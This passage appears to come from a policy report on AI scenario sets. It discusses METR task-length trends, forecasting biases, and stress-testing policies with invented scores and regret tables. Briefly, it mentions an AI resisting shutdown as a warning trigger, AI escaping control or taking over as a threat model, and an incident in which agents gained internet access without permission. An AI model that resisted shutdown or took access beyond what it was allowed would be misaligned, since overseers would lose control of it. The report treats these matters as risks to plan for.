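On this trend, AI would by early September 2027 succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person a working month, nearly three years earlier than in the OECD scenario.

The date depends on several assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues describe the AI in Progress Continues as highly reliable, but a system that fails half the time does not fit that description. They also note that the tasks AI completes 80 per cent of the time are five to ten times shorter than those it completes half the time. The 3.6-month doubling time may not last. METR (2026) reported in January that the doubling time had been around seven months between 2019 and 2025. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

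| Assumption | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure | 14 | January 2028 |
| AI must succeed 80% of the time | 18–21 | May to September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes seven months | 18 | June 2028 |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter | 28 | March 2029 |
| 80% success, with horizons ten times shorter, and seven-month doublings | 42 | May 2030 |

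Only the last row comes close to the OECD date. ErnestScribbler considered the 2.3-fold error possible in either direction, and also found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise METR's figures by 28 to 47 per cent, which would make the original date one or two months earlier.

The 33-fold difference comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticising estimates based on METR's trend, so the same discount may not apply to METR's own measurements. If it does, March 2029 could still be too early, because Naam finds the gap is growing.

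Limits on computing power could also slow the trend. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold a year. They expected this growth to slow in 2026, when reasoning training would use most of the available training compute, which was growing only fourfold a year. If the tenfold growth explains METR's recent trend, the doubling time could soon lengthen.

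The calculation also applies mostly to software. In the OECD paper's data, the time a self-driving car could go without human help doubled only every 20 months. At that rate, it would take about 11 years to go from 93 minutes to 167 hours. Judgement lags behind coding too. Newsroom America reports that METR found models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This uneven pattern resembles the OECD variant in which AI is a narrow tool, though the software tasks are much longer than that variant allows.

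The meaning of "month" also needs checking, because Hobbs and colleagues treat it as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which counts every hour of a calendar month and not just working hours. Their 24 days for software in Progress Continues therefore seem to mean 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. On METR's trend, AI would reach tasks of that length in March 2028.

### Whether a scenario can be wrong

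A scenario isn't a prediction, so a different outcome doesn't by itself refute it. A warning may fail to come true because people acted on it. But events can rule out a scenario, or part of one. The OECD scenario Progress Stalls has AI completing software tasks of about 4 hours in mid-2030. METR's figure was already 12 hours in February 2026, when the OECD published the set. Developers are very unlikely to lose this ability, so that part of the scenario was wrong from the start. The scenario's low scores for robots could still turn out to be right.

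Hobbs and colleagues point out that the same trajectories could occur on different timescales. For example, AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then level off. The plateau would then be far above the one they describe, and governments would have to prepare for different things. If authors can move a scenario to any date and any level of capability, no event can count against it, and it is of little use to planners.

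A whole scenario set can also fail if the world ends up outside the range it covers. The OECD extrapolations imply a starting date of about November 2025. A year later, the software horizon would be 4.6 hours in Progress Stalls, 6.7 in Progress Slows, 7.5 in Progress Continues and 7.9 in Progress Accelerates. METR's November figure was more than three times the highest.

This doesn't yet prove that progress has left the OECD range. The extrapolation starts from 137 minutes, but the same annex gives 217 minutes for GPT-5. Starting from 217, the horizon in Progress Continues would be about 12 hours after a year. If METR's figure of 27 hours is 2.3 times too high, the corrected figure is also about 12 hours. METR has also changed its tasks. But progress would be back on the OECD's middle path only if both corrections applied, so the set was probably too cautious about software.

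### Attaching early indicators

On these numbers, task length is also a poor early indicator of which OECD scenario is unfolding. After a year, the task lengths in Progress Slows and Progress Accelerates differ by less than 20 per cent, much less than the possible measurement error. By the time the difference is obvious, a government may have lost most of its time to prepare.

A useful indicator should differ between scenarios early on and be measured regularly by the same method. Scenario writers should also say in advance which values would point to which scenario. The Government Office for Science advises officials to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure, but leaves the choice of indicators to them.

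Its scenarios contain good candidates for warning signs, such as the gap between the best AI and the best open-weight models. The gap narrows greatly in Open Frontier and is about 18 months in Transformation Economy. In Take-Off, notable developers stop releasing open-weight models. Researchers can already measure this gap, and companies announce new releases. Unemployment is a less useful warning because the large workforce shifts in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off begin suddenly in 2029, which leaves officials a year or less before the scenario's end date.

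An indicator of this kind already exists for breakaway growth. *AI 2027* gives dated values for uplift, the speedup that AI gives to AI research. In February 2026, its authors judged that real uplift was behind the scenario, but by November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead. The update's authors now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

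The new reading rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and on its guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Together these imply that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). But METR would not be surprised by a total speedup between 1.3 and 3 times, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software research 1.5 times in early 2026. If the two measures are comparable, METR's range is too wide to show whether events are ahead of the scenario or behind it.

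## Using scenario sets to assess risk and test policies

To rank risks, an analyst usually needs to know how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is. The British, OECD and Centre for Future Generations scenario sets describe bad outcomes at length but give no numerical probabilities for them. The main dispute about using such sets to assess risk is whether leaving out these probabilities is sensible caution or a serious gap.

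### The case for and against probabilities

The Government Office for Science uses "deep uncertainty" to mean that even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Without a full list of outcomes, no one can assign a probability to each. In the OECD set, Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence too weak to rule out any of their four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict AI progress to 2030. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive" and chose them for their relevance to policy, so probabilities would not have helped it choose.

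The record of AI forecasting supports this caution. Convergence Analysis, an AI scenario research organisation, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent months debating the risk of human extinction from AI and exchanged thousands of forecasts, but their estimates did not converge. Forecasters also have no past cases to go by.

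The case for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that people who act on scenarios can't avoid judging how likely they are. Suppose a government can afford protection against only one of two disasters, which would cause £100 billion and £10 billion of damage. If the protection would work equally well against either, the government should protect against the larger disaster unless the smaller one is more than ten times as likely. If officials never write down that judgement about likelihood, nobody can challenge it. Convergence Analysis accepts much of this argument, and expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely.

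The German appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* assigns no probabilities to its three speeds of AI progress, but the institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* does assign probabilities. These may be wrong, but stating them lets readers who disagree dispute specific figures.

### How a story changes the estimate

Another problem is that people often rate a scenario as more likely when it includes a detail that looks like a cause of the outcome, even though adding detail can't make a scenario more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on this in 1983.

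For one of them, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high. The table also shows a second question for the forecasters and one for a sample of 245 Canadian students. (The averages are geometric means.)

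| Who answered | Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

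Another experiment suggests that the causal link produces the error. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman gave other students a version in which the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers work hard to supply such links because stories without them are not believable.

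The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies ("how many men out of 100?") instead of probabilities, a dispute that Collins reviews in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Other critics object that mentioning Poland may have reminded forecasters of a real danger they had overlooked, and that each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. This is a fair point about the Polish example, but if it is right, the first group's estimate was too low, and the answers still depended on which path the forecasters happened to read about.

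The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related effect when experts considered several scenarios at once. His 2005 book reports on nearly 20 years of political and economic predictions. In one exercise, experts estimated whether Canada would break up, around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the outcomes into detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

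The total was even higher, at 2.09, for the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and had been the better forecasters. When they adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, they did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' open-mindedness seems to have hurt them, because they could imagine how almost any scenario might happen.

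An invented example shows why rescaling doesn't solve the problem. An official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will escape human control and a 90 per cent chance that it won't. The official then reads five vivid accounts of how it might escape and gives each a 5 per cent chance, but leaves the 90 per cent unchanged. The total is now 115 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.15 brings the total back to 100, but the chance of escape is now 25/115, or about 22 per cent, more than double the original estimate, without any new evidence. A set with four gloomy scenarios and one hopeful one could have the same effect on its readers.

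In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock warned that scenarios can make people give too much probability to too many possibilities, but he recommended using them to imagine alternatives to what actually happened. This reminds people how uncertain they were at the time, which most of them forget once they know the outcome.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

There is very little controlled evidence on whether scenario planning leads to better decisions. The closest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The project trained some volunteers in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development, for less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes the training as a rare success in teaching people to overcome their biases.

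This is only modest support for scenario planning. The scenario course taught people to identify drivers and consider best and worst cases, but it also taught them to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, which guarded against the error Tetlock had found. The tournaments also measured the accuracy of forecasts. Governments use scenarios to improve their policies, and they could do that without forecasting any better, for example by noticing that a plan depends on a single supplier. Neither the tournaments nor the Quebec exercise tested whether scenarios improve policies.

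### Putting probabilities on ready-made scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, writes AI scenarios first and then asks people how likely they are. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, which ended in February 2026. They considered three scenarios for 2030:

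- **Slow progress:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI completes five-day coding tasks, writes high-quality novels and runs laboratories with some human help.
- **Rapid progress:** AI outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

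Economists gave the moderate scenario 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the figures for slow progress.

| Group | Slow | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 61% |
| AI experts | 38% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 55% |
| General public | 41% | 59% |

These figures add up to 100 per cent, unlike the averaged ratings in the 2022 survey by Kilian and co-authors, because respondents judged which scenario would match the real world most closely. The figure for the slow scenario therefore includes everything slower than its description, such as a complete halt. For the same reason, the 14 per cent for the rapid scenario is not the probability of breakaway growth. That scenario describes what AI can do and leaves open whether people could stop it.

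A dispute over another of the institute's surveys, this one of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), shows how much the wording matters. The institute reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that these were the chances of each scenario being the best match, and the institute agreed to correct the wording. The commenter also pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. If every expert were certain that 49 per cent of the panel would choose moderate progress, 28 per cent slow and 23 per cent rapid, they would all be certain that moderate progress would come first, but a report that treated the shares as probabilities would give it only a 49 per cent chance.

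An average also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute have combined four scenarios for 2030 with forecasts about risk and policy. But on average, only five or six people answered each question, and both organizations advise readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

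Probabilities can go out of date as quickly as scenarios. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for one model. Nearly all the progress that the experts expected over about eight months had arrived before the survey closed.

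#### How likely, and then how bad

People who agree on the probability of a scenario may still disagree about its consequences. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.5 per cent overall. In *AI 2040*, the economy grows by about 50 per cent in a single year, with AI that sounds fairly similar to the rapid scenario's. The economists gave an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050, and even the top of that range is far below 50. At least some of the dispute about AI risk is therefore about what capable AI would do to the world, and not about when it will arrive.

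The survey also served as a kind of quantitative stress test by asking about six policies, both in general and under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 59.1 per cent by 2030. They thought support for retraining would raise it by 1 point, or about 2.8 million people, offsetting less than a third of the fall, and that a universal basic income would lower it by 2 points. People who no longer need to work may be better off, however, so whether a policy passes the test depends on what it is meant to achieve.

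### A stress test, step by step

A stress test checks how well a policy would work in each scenario of a set. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes the aim as a "resilient course of action". The first step is to list the available policies and state what they are for, and the next is to assess each one in every scenario.

Two retraining schemes show how this works with the British scenarios. One teaches office workers to manage AI agents, and the other trains them for care work and skilled trades. In Slow Burn, the first scheme does well because many office workers manage several agents all day. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, it mostly fails because companies no longer need people to supervise most mental work. New jobs there need manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the second scheme still helps, although only half of the people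 AI replaces find work. In Slow Burn, the second scheme is less useful but does little harm. A government that didn't know which scenario was coming would have good reason to fund the second scheme, or at least some of each.

#### An example with three policies

Scores make such comparisons more exact. Suppose a medium-sized country has three options. It can push AI into every public service as fast as possible. It can adopt AI more slowly and pay for backups, such as staff who can run hospitals and power grids without it. Or it can restrict AI to a few approved uses. **All the scores are invented** and run from 0 (disastrous) to 10 (excellent).

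| Policy | Symbiosis | Containment | Breakaway growth | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push adoption | 10 | 7 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Keep backups | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Restrict use | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.7 | 3 |

Pushing adoption has the best average, but it is a disaster in one scenario. If officials require a score of at least 4 in every scenario, only the backups pass. A minimum of 5 would rule out all three policies, and the government would have to look for a better one.

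Another method is to compare regrets. The regret of a policy in a scenario is the difference between its score and the best score that any policy achieves there. If s(p, w) is the score of policy p in scenario w, then

regret(p, w) = (highest score in w) − s(p, w)

The best scores are 10 for symbiosis, 8 for containment and 4 for breakaway growth, which gives the following regrets:

| Policy | Symbiosis | Containment | Breakaway growth | Largest regret |
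|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push adoption | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Keep backups | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Restrict use | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Keeping backups has the smallest maximum regret, while pushing adoption has the best average. The average implicitly gives each scenario a probability of one third. The regret method uses no probabilities, so its result would be the same even if breakaway growth had a one-in-a-million chance.

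#### Finding the probability that matters

Officials don't need an exact probability to choose between the first two policies. Pushing adoption scores 3 points more than keeping backups under symbiosis, 2 more under containment and 4 less under breakaway growth. If b is the probability of breakaway growth and the rest is all containment, pushing adoption has the higher expected score when

2(1 − b) > 4b, or b < 1/3

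If the remaining probability all goes to symbiosis, the condition is 3(1 − b) > 4b, or b < 3/7. Pushing adoption is therefore better on average if the probability of breakaway growth is below 33 per cent, and keeping backups is better if it is above 43 per cent. Two officials who put it at 5 and 25 per cent would both choose to push adoption, even though they disagree widely about the future.

This answers part of the objection that AI probabilities are too uncertain to use. But the threshold depends on the scores, which are hardest to set for catastrophes. A scale that stops at 0 can give a bad year and the end of a country's independence the same score. If pushing adoption scored −20 under breakaway growth instead of 0, the threshold would fall to between 8 and 11 per cent, and the two officials would then disagree about the policy as well.

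Regret has a different weakness, because it can depend on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose a minister suggests staking the whole economy on hosting internationally inspected data centres. This scores 10 under containment, 2 under symbiosis and 1 under breakaway growth, which gives it the worst average and the largest regret. But it raises the best score under containment from 8 to 10, so the largest regret for keeping backups rises from 3 to 5, while the figure for pushing adoption stays at 4. The recommendation therefore changes from keeping backups to pushing adoption. An official who wanted a particular result could do this on purpose, so it is worth checking whether adding or removing an option changes the recommendation.

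#### Triggers for changing course

A government can also start with one policy and agree in advance when to switch. Suppose it pushes adoption but also spends enough on preparations to bring in the backups quickly, which lowers the score by 1 point in every scenario. If the warning comes in time, the scores are 9, 6 and 3. The average is 6 and the largest regret is 2, both better than for any of the original policies. If the warning comes too late, the breakaway score is 0 and the average falls to 5. On average, the plan beats simply pushing adoption only if the chance of a timely warning is more than two in three.

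A trigger combines an early indicator with instructions on who must act and what they must do. For example, if outside evaluators report that a widely used AI system has resisted being switched off, the health ministry might have to restore manual rotas in every hospital within six months. The trigger must also come early enough to leave time for the response. If training the staff takes two years and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continues, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow about 100-fold in that time (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 102). It is often safer to begin slow preparations before there is any warning.

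### Scenario analysis among other risk techniques

Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They selected ten and sorted them by the three stages of a risk assessment:

| Stage | Question | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could go wrong? | Scenario analysis, fishbone diagrams, lists of risk types |
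| Analysis | Why, how badly and how likely? | Causal maps, Delphi surveys, cross-impact analysis and two methods that focus on safeguards |
| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable? | Checklists, risk matrices |

Scenario analysis belongs to the first stage, so on this view it is not meant to supply probabilities. A company describes several futures, asks what risks each would create or worsen, and then plans its response. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett recommended doing this for periods from a few months to several years, and also for emergencies such as a stolen model or one that escapes onto the internet. Something similar to the second emergency happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained internet access without permission.

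Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence that the scenarios produced by scenario analysis actually occur, and that the method doesn't tell people which driving forces to choose. They advise companies to combine several techniques. Scenario analysis works forwards from present conditions and may reveal a danger nobody was looking for. To make a fishbone diagram, people start with a disaster, such as an AI takeover, and repeatedly ask how it could have come about, which may reveal a cause that no scenario included.

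Risk matrices can also help when probabilities are unknown. They usually combine an outcome's severity with its likelihood, but some replace likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how poorly prepared the system is. A government may not know the chance that AI agents will attack its power grid, but engineers can find out how long the grid would take to restart. This allows a rough ranking of risks, although it could lead the government to spend heavily on protection against something that will almost certainly never happen.

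#### Threat models and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis judges strategies using threat models, which describe how an existential catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how people could avoid one. In each scenario, the analyst asks whether a strategy blocks the threats and whether it helps bring about a victory. Loss of control during breakaway growth would be a threat model. Lasting containment could be a theory of victory, as could a symbiosis that institutions keep stable.

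As an illustration, Convergence Analysis combines three timelines (business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about 5) with three levels of difficulty for AI safety to give nine scenarios. Considering the two variables together matters because the best timeline may depend on how hard safety is. More time seems better, and so does easy safety, but if safety turned out to be easy, people might prefer AGI to arrive sooner for its benefits. Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law had 486 combinations, too many to examine one by one, so they considered nearly every variable separately and could have missed such interactions.

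Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful than threat models, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. They should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. The last condition is the most demanding. If a strategy kept the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent a year, the risk over a century would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If the yearly risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the period. A strategy that keeps the yearly risk constant may therefore be worth adopting only to gain time for one that reduces it.

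A theory of victory can make planners too attached to one route. A strategy that would greatly help a treaty between the United States and China may do nothing if there is no treaty. Scoring the strategy in the other scenarios would also reveal this. Convergence Analysis also warns against ignoring smaller disasters, which could weaken a society's ability to respond to a greater danger or frighten it into preparing for one.

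### Whether any decision has changed

The British government's scenarios are probably the clearest case of regular use. According to the Government Office for Science, departments across government have used the 2023 set to stress-test policies, and it remains in regular demand. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists recommended exercises for the new set. Officials should ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, where their plans would fail, which changes would help in several scenarios, and whether their own proposals make some scenarios more likely. In another exercise, backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards from 2030 to find the steps that lead to it.

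These exercises are sensible, but when the office describes how departments have used the scenarios, it does not name a policy that changed as a result. The stress tests also cover only the futures in the set. The British scenarios contain no clear case of containment, so a department that relied on them alone would have nothing to enter in the middle column of the invented table. Its plans could pass all five tests and still fail if the United States and China agreed to cap AI.

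The OECD scenarios have reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review commissioned by countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report presents the OECD's four scenarios as plausible futures for 2030. The OECD says its paper contributed to the report.

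The two publications don't confirm each other independently. Hobbs and colleagues thank the review's writing team, including Clare and Prunkl, for discussions and advice, and the review's chair, Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the OECD paper as an outside expert. The review makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. It uses the range of futures to support a general call for better risk management. That call may influence governments, but it would be hard to trace any particular law or budget to the four scenarios.

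Other projects have mostly produced material for further study. At the Threshold 2030 conference, participants worked through three scenarios of AI progress to model their economic effects. According to the *Conference Report*, the aims included finding better ways to measure those effects and identifying new research questions. Even a clear result might change little, as the economists' survey suggests. About 72 per cent of economists supported the retraining policy, but they gave it only a 10 per cent chance of becoming law.

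Koessler and Schuett therefore advise AI companies to set up procedures that ensure risk assessments affect decisions. A government could test fairly cheaply whether its own scenario work affects decisions. It would randomly choose half its departments to hold scenario workshops first, and every department would write down its plan and budget before those workshops and again three months later. Changes in the departments still waiting for their workshops would show how much plans would have changed anyway.
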